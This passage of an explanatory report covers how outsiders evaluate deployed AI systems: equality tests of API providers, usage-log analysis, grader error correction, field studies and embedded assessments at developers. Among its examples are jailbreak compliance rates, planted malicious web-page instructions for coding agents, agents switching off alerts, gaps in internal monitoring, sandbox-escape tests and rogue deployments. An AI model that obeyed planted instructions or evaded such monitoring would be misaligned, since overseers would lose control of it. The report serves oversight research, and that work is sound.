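Suppose two answers from the reference match at 12 positions on average, two from the service match at 14, and one from each match at only 10. The distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. If the service were running the same model, all three averages would be close to 12 and the distance close to zero. To check whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a distance of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the two sets differ.

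Gao and colleagues first tried this on models they had altered themselves. They asked each model to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia and collected an average of ten answers per passage. Some versions carried a *watermark*, a statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-made. Others were *quantised*, meaning the model's numbers were stored less precisely to save money. In the median case, the test had 77.4% power to detect the alteration. It was much weaker at distinguishing full precision from 16-bit precision, a mild and widely accepted change. It usually detected fine-tuning, even when the extra training was on computer code and the test used Wikipedia passages. It nearly always detected a different model, except when both came from Meta's Llama family.

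They then tested 31 commercial services, from nine companies, that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Because Meta publishes the models' weights, the researchers could produce reference answers themselves. They flagged a service only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit version, and 11 of the 31 did. Perplexity's services failed every test, and one of them was about as far from the genuine Llama model as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

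On a set of programming problems, distance correlated only moderately with difference in accuracy, so a flagged service was not necessarily worse. The test also cannot distinguish deliberate cost-cutting from a faulty setting. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, and its services passed every test. The authors disclose this and say that Together did not see the research before publication. They also released their code and data, so readers do not have to rely on that assurance alone.

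Outsiders cannot run a reference copy of a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, but if somebody saved its answers at release, they can compare later answers with those. A difference would show that something in the service had changed, which might be a new model or just a new instruction or filter.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies Model Equality Testing to "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that claim to pass requests on to well-known models. It also uses *fingerprinting*, which identifies a model by comparing its answers to chosen questions with those of known models. The researchers ran the equality test on eight model configurations from three resellers. At one reseller, the supposed GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both gave answers that differed statistically from those of OpenAI's own service on competition mathematics and difficult science questions. The two methods mostly agreed, which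 strengthens the findings. The paper warns that passing the equality test does not certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the answers collected. A reseller could serve the genuine model most of the time and a cheaper one at busy hours.

A zero-knowledge proof attached to every answer could in principle confirm that the answer came from the claimed model. But the provider has to cooperate, and speed has been a serious obstacle. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image-recognition network. In 2024, they judged such methods too slow for large language models. A statistical test is less certain, but a customer can run it without the provider's help.

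### Recent tests of public models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so testers can keep an exact copy and retest it later. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on the most secure of the three were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

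Newer models have replaced those that CAISI tested. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, so an independent repeat of its tests would be more convincing than its results alone. Anyone with enough computing power can attempt one, but a test of downloaded weights does not cover filters that a company might add when it offers the model as a service.

METR's latest tests cover public models from several developers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents METR's evidence on abilities that could speed up AI research. METR had added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original set. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology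 Review, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both results fit a common explanation of recent progress, which is that developers can train models intensively on mathematics and code because a computer can check the answers, but have no such check for a choice of research direction. Kapoor, who had criticised the ChatGPT study, welcomed the more creative tests and said much more work was needed.

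The open-ended tasks are closer to real research, but performance on them is harder to measure. Experts have to grade the work, which limits the number of runs, and METR's staff may have their own idea of a useful evaluation. METR also has limited capacity, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes results for public models, warns that a measurement may come some time after a release or not at all. Customers may use a model for months before an outsider measures it.

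AI companies' internal records suggest that the older benchmarks overstate what models can do in ordinary research. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares estimates based on METR's benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 about their own staff's use of AI. At Google, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that took people about nine minutes. At OpenAI, they reached the same success rate on tasks that took about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted for faulty tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. The benchmark estimates were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

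Part of this gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers, while someone who already knows a project may work up to ten times as fast. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would still leave a gap of three to four times. The benchmark figures in Naam's comparison are also extrapolations from a broader capability index, and the companies collected the workplace data themselves. The exact ratio is doubtful, but the direction is plausible because real work includes unclear instructions and unreliable tools that benchmark designers usually remove.

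### When the provider recognises the evaluator

A model may detect that it is being tested, and so may its provider. An evaluator's email address, payment card or burst of similar requests can reveal the test. The provider could then send those requests to a better model or apply stricter filters. It might also treat the evaluator differently without meaning to deceive anyone, for example by giving a university account higher limits or by automatically restricting an account that sends many dangerous requests.

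Developers have sometimes given public testers a special version of a model. In April 2025 Meta entered an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick in LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two answers, but released a different version for download. LMArena later said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to voters. Testers who buy the product like any other customer avoid this problem.

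Evaluators can also check whether a provider treats them differently by sending the same prompts through a known evaluator's account and several volunteers' accounts, then using an equality test to compare the two sets of answers. The volunteers should have the same subscription and settings as the evaluator and spread their requests over ordinary working hours. A difference would not prove bad intent, but the evaluator would know not to treat its own results as typical. However, a provider's terms may forbid shared accounts or false names.

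### Contracts, safe harbours and flaw reports

Some contracts forbid testing altogether. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a prominent American law school that was about to license a new AI platform from a start-up under terms that prohibited the school from conducting any "test or review" of the system. The school nearly accepted these terms, even though it had experts in AI governance and its own AI committee. The start-up removed the restriction after last-minute negotiations. Ho and colleagues suggest that the clause may have been standard wording, in which case other customers may have signed it without noticing.

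This case shows that customers should read the terms and may have more bargaining power than they think, though we cannot tell from one case how common such clauses are. US federal agencies are in a stronger position because, under government purchasing rules, their contracts must let them test and monitor AI tools in public-facing or high-stakes uses.

Independent researchers often work under the same terms as every other user, with no chance to negotiate their own. A researcher who tries to get harmful answers out of a model may look just like someone who wants to use them. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Losing an account can end a study halfway through, and the fear of losing one may deter researchers from publishing unwelcome results.

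In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a *safe harbour* for this work. Developers would promise not to sue researchers, or suspend their accounts, if they test in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. Independent reviewers could help decide who qualifies. Protecting accounts matters as much as preventing lawsuits, because most researchers are far more likely to lose an account than to be sued. The hard part is deciding who is acting in good faith before any harm occurs. A developer that decides alone could exclude its critics, but accepting everyone's word would let criminals pass off misuse as research.

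A safe harbour does not give researchers the means to run a test. Adan and colleagues describe a 2025 joint exercise by government AI institutes in which Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. The UK and Singapore led the exercise and its main testing. The published record does not show whether the Kenyan researchers ran any models or could have repeated the tests alone. An institute that cannot repeat the tests has to rely on others to find out whether a system still has a fault in the institute's own language.

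Researchers who find a flaw need somewhere to report it. A useful report gives the version and settings, the exact prompts, the transcripts, and the number of runs and failures. Without both counts, the developer can't tell a fault that occurs every time from one that occurs once in a thousand runs. In 2025 Longpre and colleagues called for standard report forms, developer-run disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a shared system for passing reports on. The shared system would help because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, whose users could remain exposed if only the first developer received the report.

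Researchers usually give a developer time to repair a dangerous flaw before they publish the details. A fixed deadline keeps the developer from delaying publication indefinitely. In the meantime, the researchers can tell customers which feature to turn off without explaining how to exploit the flaw.

### Protecting bystanders

Tests of agents can affect people who never agreed to take part. An agent with internet access may send emails, change a website or use a password it has found. The provider of a live commercial product runs the agent and chooses how it connects to the internet, so a tester using that product may have even less control than the testers had when Claude broke into three organisations' systems.

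Some tests create a risk even if the agent being tested behaves well. Suppose a tester puts a malicious instruction on a public web page to see whether a coding agent will obey it. Another customer's agent could visit the page, obey the instruction, and delete that customer's files. The tester should put the page behind a password, use an instruction that only creates a harmless marker file, and take the page down afterwards.

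The safest way to test destructive actions is in a closed copy of the services the agent needs, with invented users and data. The tester can block all other connections, limit spending and have someone watching who can stop the run. A closed copy is less realistic, though, and an agent that finds only five websites on the internet may work out that it is in a test. Testers can make the copy more detailed, or let the agent read real websites but block it from changing anything on them. Read-only access can still cause changes, because some badly built sites delete or approve things when a visitor follows a link.

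## Learning from real use: usage records, donated conversations and measured outcomes

A tester who builds a closed environment also chooses the tasks, so the results cannot show how often an agent fails for its customers. Evaluators need evidence from real use to measure that. They have four main sources, each of which leaves out some users: the usage logs that developers keep, conversations that users donate or make public, samples of a live system's output, and field studies of what happens to the people who use it.

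### Start with the claim

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators first state the claim or decision in question, then work out what evidence would support it, and only then check whether the available records contain that evidence. Evaluators who receive a large set of records may be inclined to work in the opposite order, starting with the records and looking for something to report.

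Their main example is automated driving. California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their mileage and each "disengagement", when the automated system stopped driving. The state did not intend the reports to rank companies, which test different cars on different roads. A company that tests on quiet suburban streets could report fewer disengagements than one with a safer system in a city centre. The US road-safety regulator also collects crash reports, but without the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. A company with more cars on the road will tend to report more crashes even if each car is just as safe.

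Lin and colleagues describe five ways in which records can fail to match a claim. All five could arise if an evaluator wants to know which of two coding agents more often deletes files without being asked, but has only each developer's count of customer complaints. The counts omit deletions that customers never notice (a *construct* mismatch). One agent may have run ten times as many sessions as the other (*exposure*), or work mostly on small, tidy projects (*domain*). One developer may log every complaint while the other logs only those that reach its engineers (*capture*). Each developer also decides what counts as a complaint and which figures to release (*governance*).

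Better data can fix some of these mismatches but not others. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compared crashes over 7.14 million miles without a human driver with benchmarks for human drivers. This gave the crash counts a proper denominator, but Waymo held the mileage data and had an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues would not exclude operators from such studies, because often nobody else could do them. They ask operators to disclose their definitions, data and methods, and want outsiders to repeat the analysis where possible.

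They propose that evaluators set out all these assumptions in an *evaluation contract*. The idea is conceptual, and they leave open how well it would transfer from driving to other fields. But it already means that a developer needs to work out before release what evaluators will want to count. If the developer never records how many clean-up sessions its agent runs, it cannot later calculate what share went wrong.

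### Usage logs and the Clio method

Developers hold the most complete records of how people use their systems. These records also contain medical histories, business plans and other private information. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for Anthropic to study millions of conversations without analysts reading them.

In Clio, a model first reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done, while leaving out private details. Software turns each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and sorts nearby answers into groups called clusters. A second model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a short summary. The software drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes summaries that still contain private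 information. Analysts see only the remaining clusters, arranged from broad topics to narrow ones.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Anthropic also used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines. No single conversation would have revealed the network, so this is good evidence that Clio can find problems nobody was looking for.

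Anthropic still publishes studies of this kind. It reports that a recent one covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic chooses the questions in such studies, but its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which outsiders chose them. A laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic ran the analysis on its own servers with the same tool, now called Anthropic Insights, and gave the researchers only the cluster descriptions and counts.

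The Stanford group found that over half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves. In preliminary results, METR found that newer models save people more time than older ones. METR compared the time each task took to Claude's guess of how long it would have taken without AI. Those guesses correlated with known times from an earlier study of programmers. But guesses that were all twice the true time would also correlate perfectly with it, so the correlation offers little assurance about the amount of time saved.

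According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the pilot left out customers on the company's business plans and everyone who uses Claude through its API. The Claude Code sample included only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. These samples do not cover large companies, where a coding agent that deletes files may do the most damage.

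The researchers also could not read the conversations to check whether Claude had classified them correctly. Anthropic's own staff deal with this by rewording their questions many times over several weeks. The outside teams tested theirs on WildChat, a public collection of conversations. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld all results from one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that faulty wording had distorted them.

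Anthropic's guidance on reading the clusters warns that if Claude is asked what went wrong in each conversation and can't answer "nothing", it will find a fault in every one. The instructions for naming clusters also favour clear descriptions of harm, so ordinary legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic tested Clio's accuracy on topics, but not on judgements about Claude's behaviour or the user's mood. The Oxford group's early findings depend on those judgements. Anthropic advises against using clusters to measure how common a harm is. Evaluators who want a rate should have the model sort conversations into fixed categories, including one for "nothing notable".

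Outside researchers disagree about how well the method protects privacy. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and could not, though it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) planted conversations in a local copy of Clio and report in *CLIOPATRA* that they could extract private details from up to 65% of invented medical chats. Anthropic considers such an attack on the live system extremely difficult, partly because the company reveals a study's dates only afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. Nobody has reported extracting a real user's information this way, but the risk deserves another test before the programme grows.

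### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Even with fixed categories, the grading model makes mistakes, and when failures are rare the mistakes can outnumber them. Two numbers describe the grader. *Sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of good sessions that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged sessions are a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

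flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader flags 1.2% of the coding agent's sessions, with 99% specificity and 80% sensitivity. The true rate is (0.012 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.99 − 1), or about 0.25%. In 100,000 sessions, the grader would raise 1,200 flags, about 1,000 of them false alarms. It would catch about 200 real failures and miss about 50. An evaluator who reported the flagged rate as the failure rate would overstate the problem almost fivefold.

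The correction depends on an accurate estimate of specificity. If evaluators tested the grader on 1,000 good sessions and it wrongly flagged ten, they would estimate specificity at 99%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 98.2% to 99.5%. The true failure rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 0.9%. At a specificity of 98.2%, the formula gives a negative rate, because the expected number of false alarms exceeds the total number of flags.

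Reading a random sample of the flagged sessions usually gives a more precise estimate. If people read 500 of them and found 84 real failures, about 17% of the flags would be correct. Multiplying the 1.2% of sessions flagged by 17% and dividing by the 80% sensitivity gives a failure rate of about 0.25%, with an interval of roughly 0.20% to 0.30% if the sensitivity is right. Sensitivity is harder to check because only about one in 2,000 unflagged sessions would contain a missed failure. Evaluators can estimate it by adding known failures to the sessions and counting how many the grader finds, provided those failures resemble real ones.

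A grader may also perform differently on new material, as the Stanford, Oxford and METR teams found when they moved from WildChat to Claude's traffic. Evaluators should check the grader on sessions from the system they are studying. This requires somebody to read real conversations, which Clio is designed to avoid. A small team could read a sample under the kind of secure access developers already use for sensitive documents, with users' consent or with identifying details removed.

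### Donated and public conversations

Evaluators can get some conversations without a developer's help. In 2024, Wenting Zhao and colleagues released WildChat, a collection of about one million conversations. They had offered people free use of ChatGPT models through a public website if they agreed to share their conversations for research. The public edition of a 2025 version has about 3.2 million conversations, but it leaves out those that filters flagged as toxic, so a safety evaluator may have to apply for the full set.

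Researchers have also collected conversations that people published themselves. *ShareChat*, released in late 2025, gathered more than 140,000 conversations from the public "share" links of five assistants. Users can also download their own history from a provider and donate it to researchers, who can then ask them what happened next. With both sources, researchers can read whole conversations, check the grader's decisions and let other people repeat the analysis. But they don't know how the contributors differ from other users.

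Tamkin and colleagues compared Claude's traffic with two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Coding made up 15% to 25% of conversations in all three. But WildChat had many requests for image-generation prompts, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a website where visitors try out different models, had more conversations that tested what models could do. Someone using either collection to estimate how often people ask Claude for business advice would probably get the wrong answer.

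Donated conversations can give a biased estimate of how often a system fails. Suppose a coding agent fails in 2% of sessions and people are twice as likely to donate a session that went wrong. Failures would then make up nearly 4% of the donated sessions. People may also hold back their most embarrassing or confidential conversations, which would hide failures in medical or legal advice. Researchers can reduce the bias by asking volunteers in advance to donate everything from a given month, while letting them remove private passages and counting how many they remove.

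People who post a conversation for friends have not necessarily agreed to take part in research, and the conversation may contain details about other people. Donated conversations are best for showing that a failure happens and what it looks like. To estimate how common it is, researchers need to know who was asked to donate and who refused.

### Journalists rate assistants' answers about the news

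Evaluators can also sample a live product's answers. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put a shared set of 30 questions about the news, and some of their own, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini. They rated more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, and whether the assistant separated fact from opinion.

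The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Poor sourcing was the most common problem, with serious faults such as missing or misleading references in 31% of answers. Major inaccuracies appeared in 20%, and an answer could have both kinds of problem. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

The journalists chose the questions, so the 45% describes the assistants' answers to those questions, not the answers people get in ordinary use. The journalists also told the assistants to use their own broadcaster's material where possible, which few users would do. That instruction made sourcing easier to judge but may have led to some of the errors. The broadcasters also had an interest in the result, since AI assistants compete with them for readers and draw on their work. Using many organisations and common criteria limits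 the influence of any one newsroom but does not remove an interest they all share.

When Reuters reported the study, it had asked the companies for comment and cited earlier statements in which OpenAI and Microsoft said they were trying to reduce invented answers. In the BBC's own part of the study, 37% of answers had significant problems, down from 51% in a BBC study a few months earlier. The fall cannot be attributed to the BBC's criticism, because the companies had updated their models in the meantime and the questions were not identical. All four companies have since changed their assistants again, so the figures are now mainly useful as a baseline for a repeat study.

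### Counting sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted its images publicly, so outsiders could sample both the requests and the results. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images and classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH applied this share to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days and estimated that about three million were sexualised.

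Two other teams made their own estimates. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported a New York Times analysis that used one AI model to find images of women and another to identify which were sexual. Reporters checked a selection by hand. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates online platforms, used a Google model to grade images.

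| | CCDH | Conger and colleagues | Bouchaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Images examined** | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| **Period** | 29 December to 8 or 9 January | 1 to 7 January | 25 December to 1 January |
| **What counted** | Photorealistic images of people in sexual situations or in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, and images showing sexual fluids | Sexualised images of women | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis |
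| **Share of images** | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |

The shares differ mainly because the teams counted different things over different days. CCDH sampled 20,000 images, so random sampling error would change its total by only about 30,000 either way, far less than a change in the definition would. Because all three teams found the problem on a very large scale, that conclusion is more convincing than any one estimate. None of the shares measures how many people were harmed. CCDH did not look at the requests, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, so its total includes pictures of invented people as well as altered photographs of real ones.

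CCDH's estimate for children is less certain. It found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, and scaled this up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Grading errors matter even more here, because wrongly flagging one ordinary image in 200 would produce about 100 false alarms, as many as CCDH found. Engadget reports that CCDH used an AI tool to identify sexualised images, while a spokesperson told South West Londoner that the estimate came from a manually reviewed sample. If people checked all 101, false alarms are a much smaller concern, though the reviewers still had to judge age from appearance. Bouchaud manually checked the images that the Google model had marked as showing people aged 18 or younger, about 2% of the sample, and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal attire. That rate is lower than CCDH's, but the two analyses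 covered different periods and used different definitions.

X and xAI did not respond to the New York Times's request for comment. X had already limited image generation by Grok's X account to paying users, on 8 or 9 January depending on the source, and had announced measures on 14 January to stop the account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that, in a later sample, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January.

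The second sample is good evidence that Grok's public output had changed, but it doesn't show which measure changed it. It also covered different users. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026) reports that verified accounts made 22% of the images before the first restriction and virtually all of them afterwards. People could still make more explicit images on Grok's own website and app, where the results were private. Anyone who measured only the public posts could have concluded that the problem was nearly solved, when some of it had moved to the website and app.

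The company made later changes under pressure from Ofcom, which enforces Britain's online safety law. Ofcom opened an investigation in January and used its legal powers to obtain information that outside researchers could not collect. By October 2026 the company, now called SpaceXAI, had stopped UK users from viewing, making or sharing pornographic content with the standalone chatbot, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026). Ofcom had not yet decided whether X broke the law.

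### Measuring outcomes in the field

Logs and output samples record what a system did, but rarely what happened afterwards. If a coding agent deletes a file, the agent's developer may never learn whether the customer restored it from a backup in a minute or lost a month's accounts. Customers know this, so a field study can start with them. It can also reach the business users Anthropic left out of its samples.

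A field study compares what happens with and without the AI system. Jabbour and colleagues suggest comparing the outcomes of the whole decision process, because a person may correct the system's mistakes or make new ones by trusting it too much. They also recommend using several measures and checking whether results differ between groups of people. For the coding agent, evaluators might count lost files, hours spent on repairs and time to finish a project. An agent that finishes projects sooner but doubles the hours spent on repairs could still be a poor choice for a small company with no one available to make the repairs.

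Comparing teams that chose to adopt an agent with teams that didn't can mislead, because the adopters may be more skilled or have simpler projects. A company could avoid this problem by randomly assigning half its teams to get the agent in January and the other half in June, then comparing the two halves during the months between. Teams that share code need to be in the same half, because otherwise a file deleted by one team could be recorded as a loss for a team in the other half.

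In a study in early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers and randomly decided, for each of 246 tasks in their own projects, whether they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since, so the result is weak evidence about today's agents. It is still a strong reason to measure outcomes rather than rely on users' own estimates of the benefit.

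When METR tried to repeat the study with newer tools, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks that they might have had to do unaided. The remaining tasks were probably those where AI helped least, so METR warned that its new estimates were unreliable and likely to understate the benefit. Finding people willing to work without a system becomes harder as they depend on it more. Evaluators can instead randomly assign people to the old or new version of an agent. Recruiting for this kind of study is easier, but it can only show whether the new version is better than the old one.

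Missing participants can also make an agent look better than it is. A company that has a bad experience may abandon the agent before researchers arrive, or refuse to let them publish. Evaluators should recruit companies before they start using the agent and keep counting those that stop. They should also agree with the developer to record every update, because a change of model halfway through could otherwise be mistaken for employees getting better at using the agent. Even a large company will have too few sessions to measure serious but rare harms, so evaluators will need to combine results from several companies that use the same definitions.

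## Evaluators working inside the developer

Field studies and usage records cover what a system does for customers, but not the agents a developer uses in its own research, which may have access to the company's code and computing power. To assess those agents, evaluators need to see the developer's own systems. In an *embedded assessment*, they get roughly the access an employee would have, usually while working in the developer's offices.

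*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) sets out the case for this approach and the choices it involves. Evaluators on the premises can examine the developer's live internal systems, question the people who built them, and ask for more data when an answer doesn't make sense. If the developer instead built a copy for outsiders to test remotely, they would struggle to confirm that it matched the live version, which engineers change constantly. Working on the premises also lets the developer keep sensitive material on its own machines instead of opening access over the internet. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about.

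### Seven design choices

Charnock and colleagues identify seven questions that a developer and its evaluators should settle before the work starts. They describe several options for each and say which they prefer.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Monitoring of internal agents; the agents' security controls and permissions; the models' alignment | All three, as a minimum |
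| **Information** | Infrastructure, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| **Duration** | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| **Timing** | When the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | Ongoing, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| **Terms** | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protections | Agree on all four in advance |
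| **Disclosure** | Nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| **Escalation** | None, a senior safety employee, the board or a similar body, or a government body | The senior employee first, then the board, and eventually government for the worst cases |

Embedded evaluators can check each step of the developer's internal monitoring. If a coding agent used by the developer's own engineers switches off an alert, the monitoring software might never receive a record of that session. It might also receive the record and fail to flag it, or flag it to a reviewer who reads it a week later. High overall coverage is not enough, because the unmonitored traffic may include the most dangerous work. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, yet the software that reads its agents' reasoning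 did not run on the cybersecurity tests from which agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic has acknowledged that it has not extensively evaluated the human review of flagged sessions.

Security controls limit what an agent can do when monitoring fails. Anthropic reports that it runs only some of its internal agents in a *sandbox*, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. Evaluators could find out what the other agents do and whether any of them need a sandbox too. They could tell a capable model to try to escape from a real sandbox and measure how long any escape goes unnoticed. They could also check that each agent has only the passwords, data and computing power that its task requires.

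To assess alignment, evaluators would test models for behaviour such as deception throughout training and internal use. Training records matter because a mistake in training can make later evidence unreliable. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had led it to base rewards partly on a model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. Such rewards can make the written reasoning a less reliable guide to behaviour. METR could not rule out this kind of training when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol from outside, but an embedded evaluator could check how the developer had set the rewards.

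Charnock and colleagues want developers to provide any further information evaluators request or explain why they refuse. Staff may be the most useful source because they know which safeguards they distrust, but they may not say so in front of a manager. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA.

How long evaluators stay affects what they can conclude. Evaluators who stay can track changes and test whether a repair works without arranging another visit. They also make it harder for a developer to improve appearances before an inspection. Charnock and colleagues accept regular visits of flexible length, with follow-up visits after major events, as a temporary substitute for staying.

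Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not just a verdict. Cotra works at METR but writes in a personal capacity. Researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and what companies say about it is often too vague to verify. Cotra therefore thinks outside investigators should work more like scientists than auditors, and that readers need the evidence to judge whether an investigation was any good. Publication also helps other developers, because companies seldom share details with competitors in private. Cotra accepts that limited staff time and trade secrets rule out full transparency.

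Evaluators also need to know what to do if the developer ignores a finding. If they reported that the coding agent could switch off its own alerts, the responsible senior employee would have to respond. If nothing changed, they could go to the board or to another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Without the right to go above that employee, evaluators might have to wait until their next public report to raise the problem again. Charnock and colleagues also want developers to publish which recommendations they will adopt and report their progress.

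### Regular reviews of whole companies

Outside evaluators have traditionally timed their work to product launches, which makes little sense for models that a company uses internally for months or never sells. METR's *november 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into public reports on the industry.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, was the first attempt. It covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report without needing their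 approval.

METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It asked what harmful actions the agents could take, whether they might try, and whether the company's safeguards would stop them. METR found a small rogue deployment plausible, but did not think the agents could have made one that would withstand serious efforts to shut it down.

The fixed period let METR examine the four companies at the same point in a fast-moving field. But it also meant that the findings were about two months old when they appeared, and METR expected the danger to grow substantially within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

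The companies could also withdraw at any time before approving the disclosure of their information, without METR announcing it. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR says its need for good relations with the companies affected the design of the process and some of its smaller judgements. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers would have found it hard to identify a company with unusually poor safeguards from a report written this way.

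### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. It said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators who had seen that information could instead tell the public their conclusions.

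Six METR employees have office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They also have company laptops, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

The METR team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture (the design of the neural network). Without customer data, it cannot count how often a coding agent deletes customers' files, so its work complements studies of usage records but cannot replace them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators measure whether a new architecture gives a model more control over the reasoning it writes down, which would make monitoring less reliable. Without architectural details, evaluators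 might still measure this by testing the model's behaviour, but they would find the result harder to explain.

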